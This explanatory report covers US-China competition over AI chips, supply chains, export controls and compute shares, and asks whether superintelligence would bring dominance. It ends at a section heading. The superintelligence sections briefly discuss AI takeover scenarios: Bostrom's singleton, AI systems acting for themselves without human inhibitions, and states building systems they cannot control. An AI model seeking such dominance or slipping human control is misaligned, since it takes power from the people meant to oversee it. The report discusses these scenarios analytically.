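# Competition between States over AI Computing Power, and Whether Superintelligence Would Bring Dominance

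## What compute is, and what a decisive advantage would be

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence. Most of it sits in large data centres full of specialised chips, and one or two firms can control an entire stage of the supply chain for those chips. States, above all the United States and China, compete for compute partly because they want productive industries and strong armed forces, and AI now affects both. They are also motivated by some analysts' claim that the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain, would gain a military and economic lead that no rival could undo.

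### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A computer combines these numbers with an input, such as a question or an image, through multiplication and addition to produce an output. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another's results, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units can do thousands of them at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that this parallel processing makes AI chips much better at the job than the ordinary processor in a laptop. The first AI chips were graphics chips, or GPUs, built to draw images on screens. Researchers began using them for neural networks around 2010 to 2012, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues recount in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the networks then grew very quickly.

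Training is the computation that produces a model. The computer processes a very large amount of data, measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the model's weights, and repeats. For a leading model, this takes thousands of tightly linked chips and runs for weeks or months. Inference is the computation a finished model uses to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. One copy of a model needs only a few chips for inference, but a million copies working all day need a great many, so a country that downloads or steals a good model still needs the hardware to use it widely. Developers also use compute for experiments that never become products, so *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, counts research as a third use.

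### How compute is counted

The basic unit of compute is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. Engineers rate a chip by its operations per second and a training run by its total number of operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a fast but imprecise format. If a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their peak speed, the training run uses 100,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 6 × 10^26 operations.

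Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Slow memory, weak networking or poor software can leave much of a chip's peak unused, so two countries with equal stocks by this measure may get quite different amounts of work from them. The chip counts are also estimates. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two, and the counts include chips that buyers have received but may not yet have switched on.

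Data-centre builders prefer to measure the size of a site in gigawatts. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so a million of them have a rated power of 0.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility draws about twice the rated power of its chips once servers, networking and cooling are included, so a million H100s need about 1.4 gigawatts. Power is a good guide to the size of a site but a poorer guide to how much it can compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Both figures date from January 2026, and the stock has been growing fast.

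### From lithography machine to data centre

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the world's AI chips. Huawei is the main Chinese designer. The American companies send their designs to foundries, which manufacture the chips under contract. The foundries depend on machines they buy from other companies.

The hardest of those machines to make is the lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon disc called a wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML says in *EUV lithography systems* that it spent more than €6 billion on research into the technology over 17 years. Money alone also does not produce more machines quickly. In October 2026, ASML warned that its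 planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026).

China has no commercial extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. When James (2026) surveyed China's lithography makers in August for *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, they were aiming to make five of the older deep-ultraviolet machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and a Chinese EUV prototype had yet to produce a chip. Two months later, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source, compared with several hundred watts in commercial machines. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, judged the system to be three to five years from mass production.

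Taiwan's TSMC had 75% of the world's contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Those figures include cheap chips for cars and washing machines, so they understate TSMC's share of advanced chipmaking. Sastry and colleagues put its share of contract work at "10 nanometres" and below at about 90% in 2020. (Such labels name generations of manufacturing technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.) TSMC makes the processors for all four American designers. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, by Epoch AI, estimates that roughly 16 weeks pass between fabricating a processor and shipping the finished chip.

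A processor this fast would spend most of its time waiting for data if it relied on ordinary memory. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Three firms supply it. South Korea's SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had reached 10% of the general market for working memory by then, up from 4% a year earlier, but it does not appear among the suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

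A separate step, called advanced packaging, joins the memory to the processor. TSMC again does most of this work, setting the parts side by side on a thin layer of densely wired silicon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the limit, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the four American designers' spending on components. Processor wafers were easier to get because AI chips took only about 11% of advanced capacity and their designers could outbid makers of phones and PCs. As AI's share rises, less capacity remains for them to win from other buyers.

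Finished chips go into servers in data centres, whose owners are mostly large American cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity used by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A chip can be located in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a customer in a third, which makes it hard to say how much compute a state has.

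### Why chips are easier to withhold than ideas

AI needs data, algorithms and compute, and a government could in principle try to hold a rival back by denying it any of the three. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is by far the most practical one to deny. Once someone publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and many people can use it at the same time. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can unplug them, and the capacity one user is using is unavailable to anyone else. Even a hacker who breaks into a data centre can use it only until the owner notices.

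Trained models fall in between. The weights are a file, so a thief or an insider can copy them, but running them requires chips.

Chips are also easier to count than talent or know-how, and large data centres are hard to hide because they can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues concede that some could be built underground or inside other industrial sites, and a satellite picture of a building doesn't show which models run inside it. The narrow supply chain probably matters most. A government that can influence ASML, TSMC and three memory makers can influence nearly the whole supply of advanced AI chips. The United States has tried to do this with export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers.

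Withholding compute has limits. Better algorithms get the same result from less compute, and some specialised systems, including military ones, need little. A country cut off from chips also has strong reasons to smuggle them and to build its own.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that can only play chess doesn't qualify, even if it beats everyone.

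The usual argument for expecting superintelligence soon after human-level AI goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human ability would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

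The argument implies that AI would keep improving, but not how fast. If the first round of improvement took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit inside two years (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2). If each round were harder and took longer than the last, the process would take decades. The actual pace depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out and how much research has to wait for experiments, which also need chips.

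How quickly AI reaches superintelligence matters a great deal for competition between states. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale notes that early writers often imagined hand-written programs that could rewrite themselves in hours or weeks, leaving the first project far ahead. Today's models need long training runs, and pimpale expects the development of strong superintelligence to take months to years. Several projects could then be advancing at the same time, with none far ahead of the others.

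### Lead, capacity and intent

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and in other ways, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The holder could then form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom chiefly had in mind an AI, or the project that builds one, as the holder. In arguments about the United States and China, the holder is a state, which adds the assumption that the state controls its AI.

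Writers often move from saying that a state would be ahead to saying that it could dominate, which is a much stronger claim. A state is ahead if it has better models or more chips than a rival, perhaps by a few months, but it can dominate only if the rival could not stop it whatever the rival did. The size of the lead this would take depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Several states can already destroy a great deal without being able to dominate anyone. The same entry observes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a dominant power may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

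In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an example that suggests how far a project might be from a decisive advantage. A project with a budget of a billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times more productive. A great power starts from a far larger base than a laboratory, so it would need a much smaller multiple, but its rivals are also large.

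Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. The standard illustration is the American lead in nuclear weapons after 1945. Some American officials argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the likely death toll, and the United States never launched one. The example is open to dispute, because the United States may not have had a decisive advantage to use. One of KatjaGrace's commenters thought the early bombs could have let the United States take over the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and was unlikely to collapse after losing a few cities.

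Pimpale would include willingness to act in the definition of a decisive advantage, arguing that an option no leader would ever take, even in retaliation, gives no real advantage. This definition is sensible for predicting what a government will do, but it is less useful to the government's rivals, who have to plan around what it could do and cannot be sure of its restraint. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom also worries that AI systems acting for themselves may lack many human inhibitions, such as people's usual reluctance to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

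### The main positions

One camp wants the United States and its allies to keep the best chips from China for as long as possible. Another would rather sell them to China so that it keeps depending on American technology. China's government is trying to build a supply chain it can run without foreign permission.

Some analysts expect superintelligence to give the first state that has it the means to defeat any opponent, including nuclear powers. Others expect it to bring what the research organisation RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, an economic lead that reinforces itself until the state behind cannot restore the balance. Sceptics of both views expect rivals to copy, buy or steal the technology they need to compete again before a lead in AI becomes dominance. Others argue that racing is self-defeating because it invites sabotage or attack and pushes states to build systems they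 cannot control. Some observers doubt that China is racing for superintelligence at all.

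## How control of compute decides which states can use AI at scale

A state can use compute to train a model, to run experiments that lead to a better one, or to run a finished model. It can have plenty of chips for training a model but far too few to run it at scale.

### Training and experiments

Better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months, as Egan reports in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). If a follower's largest possible training run is one eighth the size of the leader's, three such halvings would let it match the leader's current model after about 24 months, or sooner if it acquired more chips in the meantime. The Chinese company DeepSeek caught up much faster, releasing its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, which performed about as well. Egan notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek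 had drawn on OpenAI's know-how, either through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) or through informal conversations in Silicon Valley.

A chip shortage may therefore only delay a capable state in getting a good model. It is a bigger obstacle to getting the best one, because each advance at the frontier has so far needed far more compute than the last, and there is no earlier model to copy.

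AI developers also need compute for much more than final training runs. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute on experiments, and other labs show the same pattern. Researchers try a new design, data mix or training method on a small model, keep what works and repeat the test on a larger one. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with computing power equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's leading model in 2023) at the same time. A country with only enough chips for one large run can use known methods but will struggle to develop new ones.

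A lab with more chips can run more experiments at once and, increasingly, more of the AI systems that write the code and plan the experiments. Research speed grows more slowly than the number of chips, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this compute advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. The speedup is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same pattern held at larger ratios, a lab would need four times its rival's compute to do research twice as fast, and nine times to do it three times as fast.

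Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The gap between individual labs is smaller, presumably because several American labs share the national total. China could then narrow the gap by pooling its chips in one project, an objection Parrack discusses.

### Inference and the number of agents

How much work a state gets from a model it already has depends on inference. An AI agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task on its own, writing text and using software tools. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The number of agents a stock of chips can run is a simple calculation:

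agents running at once = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

As an illustration, if the leading state had one million chips that each generated 1,000 tokens per second, and each agent used 100 tokens per second, it could run 10 million agents. A rival with the same model and one eighth of the chips could run 1.25 million, so it could write programs just as good but only one eighth as many. Agents can also work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. If an agent got as much done in an hour as a person, which is a large assumption, the leader would have the equivalent of 42 million extra full-time workers and the rival 5.25 million.

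Real throughput varies a lot. A chip produces the most tokens when it serves many requests at once, but each user then gets them more slowly, as Tom's Hardware explains in *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*. The same chips can therefore run many slow agents or fewer fast ones. Slow agents could read through an archive, but stopping a cyberattack in progress takes fast ones. The number of agents also depends on the model they use. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that the world could soon run on cheap models. Far fewer could run on the largest models.

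The ratio of chips between two countries is also only a rough guide to the ratio of agents they can run. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI introduces an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold by that index, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A state with an eighth of another's operations per second might run more or fewer than an eighth as many agents, and probably fewer if its chips have slow memory.

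No leading developer can give all its chips to inference. OpenAI, which has about a billion users, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research. This split is harder for a state with few chips. Parrack shows this with a calculation in which the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China puts half of its unit into research, it has 0.5 left to run AI for its economy and armed forces. The United States can match that research effort with 0.5 of its own and keep 8.5, 17 times what China has left. If four American labs each matched it separately, the United States would keep seven units, still 14 times what China has left.

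Better algorithms don't necessarily help the state with fewer chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post on a newsletter about the geopolitics of AGI, uses DeepSeek as an example to argue that efficiency gains can close a gap in capability without closing the gap in deployment. Once an efficient method is public, the leader can apply it to more chips.

Eight times as many AI agents would rarely produce eight times the output. An economy that already has plenty of AI programmers gains little from another million if it is short of factories, laboratory results or customers. The number of agents probably matters more when AI systems work directly against each other. Parrack expects the American advantage to be large enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker China fields. That may give less protection than it seems to, because defenders have to cover every target an attacker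 might choose.

### How much compute each country has

The best recent figures by country come from customs records, which are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. 何 also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If those chips provide 10% of the compute, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

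Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Ten per cent of that, or 1.7 million, is about as much as OpenAI alone was using in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

Ownership is similarly concentrated. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the researchers assign rented compute to the cloud company that owns it and don't try to say which country the compute is in. They put a significant minority of the total under "Other" because they can't trace the buyers.

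Epoch AI's ownership figure for China covers chips bought by companies based there, whether or not the state has a stake in them. It leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate would make up about a third of China's real total. If an estimate puts China behind by nine to one but misses a third of its chips, the true ratio is six to one. Still, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI considers it unlikely that smuggling has brought in the millions of chips China would need to come close to the large American cloud companies.

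Researchers can also count data centres, but they miss more that way. Epoch AI tracks more than 60 very large sites, finished or under construction, and only three are in China, as Liang reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026). All the tracked sites together account for about 27% of the world's AI compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters and treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. Counting data centres of every kind is even less informative. Stanford HAI finds that the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but many of those do ordinary storage and web hosting.

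Excluding smuggling, most recent estimates of the ratio are between seven and nine to one. The writer Dan Wang uses seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), and the customs data give about the same. The one-eighth in the example above is within that range.

These shares could change quickly, because most of the world's AI compute is new. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, chips sold in the last twelve months provide about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold. A country that stopped buying would lose most of its share within two years, and a newcomer with enough money and a willing supplier could build a large share just as fast.

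Very little of this compute is ready for governments to use. The five developers whose use Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI) together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reaches a similar conclusion. Google and Meta, for instance, use a large but undisclosed amount of compute to choose advertisements and recommend posts. In an emergency, the US government could try to redirect some of those chips, but it would have to pay the owners or compel them.

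### Electricity

Chips need electricity. China generates more than twice as much of it as the United States and adds several times as much new generating capacity each year. American companies often have to wait for a grid connection. Egan names energy supply as a constraint on their plans, as does *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy. The paper recommends supplying data centres directly with solar and wind power until they can connect to the grid. *US vs China*, an anonymous comparison site and so a weak source, goes further and says that power limits the growth of American compute in a way that it doesn't limit China's.

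For now, China is short of chips rather than electricity. At 1.4 gigawatts per million, its roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents would need about 2.4 gigawatts, or perhaps twice that with less efficient chips. China adds more generating capacity than that in a typical week. Huawei, its largest AI chip designer, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where coal and wind power are abundant. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

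China's electricity would matter much more if China could make or buy enough good chips. It could then connect them to power quickly, while American companies might have chips sitting in warehouses. Extra power can also partly make up for poor chips, because an operator can run more of them, but only if factories can produce that many. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world compute, measured by power, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. That would still leave China far behind the United States.

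### Location, ownership and law

An American cloud company might own a data centre in Malaysia, fill it with Nvidia chips and rent the capacity to a Chinese firm. The chips would be Malaysian in customs data and American in ownership data, but the Chinese firm would be using them. Each government would have some hold over the site. Malaysia could cut the power or send in the police. The United States could order the company to close the customer's account, and could refuse a licence for replacement chips. China would have the weakest hold, although its firm would benefit until Malaysia or the United States acted.

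The arrangement is useful to China because, as the researcher Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, nobody needs to have an AI chip on site to use it. Users can log in from another country, so a rule about where chips may go does not by itself determine who may use them.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the companies based in a country from the activities on its soil, across 137 elements of the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine elements, but production and operations on Swiss territory account for only one. Vietnam, by contrast, is linked to one element through its own companies and four through its territory, including a share of chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

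The location of a data centre still matters in a crisis, because the host government can seize it whatever the contract says, and an enemy can attack it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly draw the attention of adversaries who want to harm a rival. A state that puts its compute abroad because it is short of electricity at home has to rely on someone else to guard it.

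### Why states without frontier AI risk lasting dependence

Outside the United States and China, most countries have very little compute. *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 Europe will own about 5% of the world total, and all other countries except the United States and China about 11% combined. Most individual states would have well under 1%.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht argues that these states could fall behind permanently. He assumes that AI keeps improving, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that power goes to whoever puts the best AI to use. Under those conditions, Americans have some protection against losing their jobs or their influence, because they elect the government that can tax and regulate the developers. Voters in Chile or Poland lack this protection because they don't elect that government.

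Those countries also can't count on buying what they need. AI developers and the US government have three reasons to serve American customers first: rivals may distil a model they can query, criminals may misuse it, and there may not be enough tokens for everyone. Leicht cites events in 2026 as evidence. In April, Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model to a short list of organisations, all of them American. When the company wanted to widen the list, the US government objected, citing security and a shortage of compute. OpenAI then limited the release of its own cybersecurity model. Later the administration used its export control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, which cut off the whole world from Claude Fable 5.

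That last cut-off lasted only from 12 June, when Anthropic withdrew its models, to 1 July, when it restored them, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It still showed foreign customers that the US government could take away a product they were already paying for.

Leicht worries that even a two-month delay would compound if it became permanent. That is doubtful in most of the economy. If AI raised growth to 5% a year, a country that was always two months behind would have 0.8% less output than it would without the delay. At 30% growth, faster than any large economy has ever grown, the shortfall would be about 4.5%. The gap would widen only if the delay lengthened, if foreign buyers got fewer tokens as well as getting them later, or if early users did something in those two months that the others couldn't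 undo.

Leicht does give reasons to expect some of this. One is that the companies just behind the frontier, whose cheaper models many countries rely on, have less and less compute relative to the leaders, and Chinese developers seem to be giving up on open releases. Another is that AI competes directly with AI in hacking, financial trading and some other fields, so a model isn't good enough if the opponent has a better one. Two months could be plenty of time to break into a bank or a ministry. Countries are also exposed to these risks whether or not they use AI themselves, because foreign criminals and competitors will use it.

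### What these states can do

A government can build its own cluster, which is the most literal form of "sovereign" AI. Nobody can then cut off its access to the chips by closing an account. But the chips almost certainly come from an American designer and a Taiwanese factory, and they need replacing after some years. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how much compute most countries could import. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule, but Egan thinks the rule convinced other governments that the United States was able and willing to control their access.

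Leicht argues mainly against trying to build a national rival to the American developers. Rich countries such as those in Europe lack the capital and the concentration of talent, and the gap grows as good models help build better ones. To give a domestic developer a market, governments would have to keep out better foreign models, as procurement rules in parts of Europe and East Asia have started to do. Companies that had to use worse AI would then fall behind foreign competitors and ask for protection too, so protection would spread from one industry to the next. South Korea and Taiwan once protected their industries and then returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than everyone else at the time, which Leicht doesn't expect of countries with ageing populations.

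This is a strong argument against shutting out American AI, but a weaker one against owning some chips. A country could buy the best foreign models for daily use and keep a cluster in reserve to run tax collection, hospitals and the armed forces if a supplier cut it off. With the earlier illustrative figures, 10,000 chips would run 100,000 agents. At tens of thousands of dollars per chip, the hardware would cost a few hundred million dollars, which many middle-sized countries could afford.

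Renting compute is cheaper and faster than building it, and the customer always gets current hardware. But rented compute is also the easiest to cut off, since the owner or the owner's government can end access within hours. Egan suggests technical methods that would keep a foreign customer's data private from the cloud company, which would ease worries about spying but would not prevent a cut-off.

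Anyone can download an open-weight model, and once a ministry has the file, no supplier can take it back. The ministry still needs chips to run the model, so open weights are worth more to a country that has its own cluster than to one that rents computing power. The model also becomes outdated, and the developer may not publish the next version.

The remaining option, which Leicht favours, is to bargain. American developers are short of sites and power, and American voters have limited patience with data centres. Other countries can offer land, electricity, money or public tolerance, and ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return. Leicht thinks Washington would find it hard to go back on such a deal, because it would lose computing capacity that someone had already paid for. That may be too hopeful, since the government went ahead with the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 even though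 it hurt an American company.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in this direction. Its 2025 agreement with the United States, as Egan describes it, provides for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Such partners may not get the most advanced compute, however. Egan wants the United States to keep frontier training at home and among its closest allies, and to supply other partners with compute below the frontier, which would give them plenty of AI but leave them dependent. Egan also proposes security measures for the Gulf states, partly to ensure that they never overtake the United States.

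Some countries make things the leading AI powers can't easily replace, such as ASML's lithography machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips. Leicht advises these countries to invest more in what they already do well. Germany, Italy and Japan have manufacturing skills that an AI-driven economy would need for robots and medicines, and India has biotech production. Governments may not know how strong their position is. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with each country's actual place in the supply chain and found that some countries' strategies didn't match their real assets. The policies tended to mention familiar things, such as language models and investment, and to omit materials, design, packaging and networking equipment.

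Small producers would have more influence if they acted together. The Carnegie Endowment paper proposes that democracies speed up investment in one another's infrastructure, agree on industrial policy for critical minerals and other bottlenecks outside their control, and do joint research on AI security. Washington would probably lose more by suddenly cutting off its partners in such a coalition. The United States would still own most of the compute, so the partners would not be equal.

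### Whether access stays cheap

Leicht's conclusion depends on the best AI being scarce and on older AI being a poor substitute. A more optimistic view is that countries will buy AI from competing sellers, as they do medicines or aircraft, and that open models will keep the price down. Prices so far support this view. According to Epoch AI research that Stewart summarises, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. China also has its own reasons to sell. A JPMorganChase report on US-China competition describes a Chinese strategy of cheap, "good enough" open models and aggressive exports, especially to the developing world. A government that Washington refuses to supply would then have another supplier.

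Open models can also do serious work. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The model worked out the weaknesses from fixes that had not yet reached users. A country could use this ability to find holes in its own systems, and attackers could use it to find them too. This fits Leicht's point that countries are exposed to AI whether or not they use it.

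The optimistic view faces two difficulties. First, American sellers may compete fiercely on price, but they all answer to one government, which restricted several of their models at once in 2026. Second, there may not be enough tokens to go around. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Sevilla finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, tokens from old models might still be cheap, but the newest models would go to the buyers first in the queue, whom Leicht expects to be American. Chinese data centres, with about a tenth of the world's compute, could not make up the shortfall. Chinese sellers could give away their models' weights, but then customers would again need chips to run them.

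How much control of compute matters depends on what a country wants AI for. A tax office or a school can probably manage with a six-month-old model, and it can switch suppliers if the price goes up. Cheap access to last year's model would not help a central bank much if someone were attacking it with this month's.

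## Whether to withhold chips from China, sell them, or build without them

The United States has used its control over the chip supply mainly against China, whose recorded stock of AI computing power is about a tenth of the world's. Since 2022 Washington has tightened its export controls, loosened them and tightened them again, because American officials and companies disagree about the effect of selling chips to China. Sales give a rival more AI, but blocking them may lead Chinese customers to buy from Huawei instead.

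### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the cut-off at the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. BIS updated the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to ship such chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The withdrawal of a later rule left exporters unsure about this requirement, so BIS confirmed it in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

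That later rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) days before President Biden left office. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. A group of countries led by the United States would have had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, while China and other arms-embargoed countries would have had none. Dozens of other countries would each have had a national cap on total computing power. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule would apply to a vast range of mainstream products, whatever their use. Its members stood to lose sales under the caps, but some foreign governments objected too. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

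On 8 December 2025 the administration went further and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy until then. President Trump said the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS put the decision into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule set fairly strict conditions. Sales could not use up foundry capacity needed for American customers, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of that product's shipments within the United States. Buyers also had to screen their own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

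Chinese companies bought few H200s or none. Beijing had already blocked imports of the H20, and McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If so, Beijing should have accepted the H200, unless it was holding out for even better chips, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwells. It seems more likely that the Chinese government wanted to keep the home market for Huawei and saw little point in relying on a supply that Washington had just reopened by regulation and could close the same way.

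In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models, making Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced ones until 1 July. The department did this even though it had declined for a year to enforce the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so American developers could not assume from that rule's lapse that their models were exempt from export controls.

### The case for denial

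McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. On this view, the American lead in AI rests only on computing power, and selling chips to China gives that lead away. The compute needed for a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country whose supply grows more slowly falls further behind each year.

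McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the sale would add about 3 million H100-equivalents to a recorded Chinese stock of about 1.7 million. China could not make 3 million H100-equivalents in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally and each put its share in one data centre, each data centre would be nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when McGuire wrote.

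David Feith, who worked on technology policy at Trump's National Security Council in 2025, also favours withholding chips from China. CFR is a think tank and does not sell chips, but McGuire worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council and is defending controls that his former colleagues helped to write.

### The case for selling

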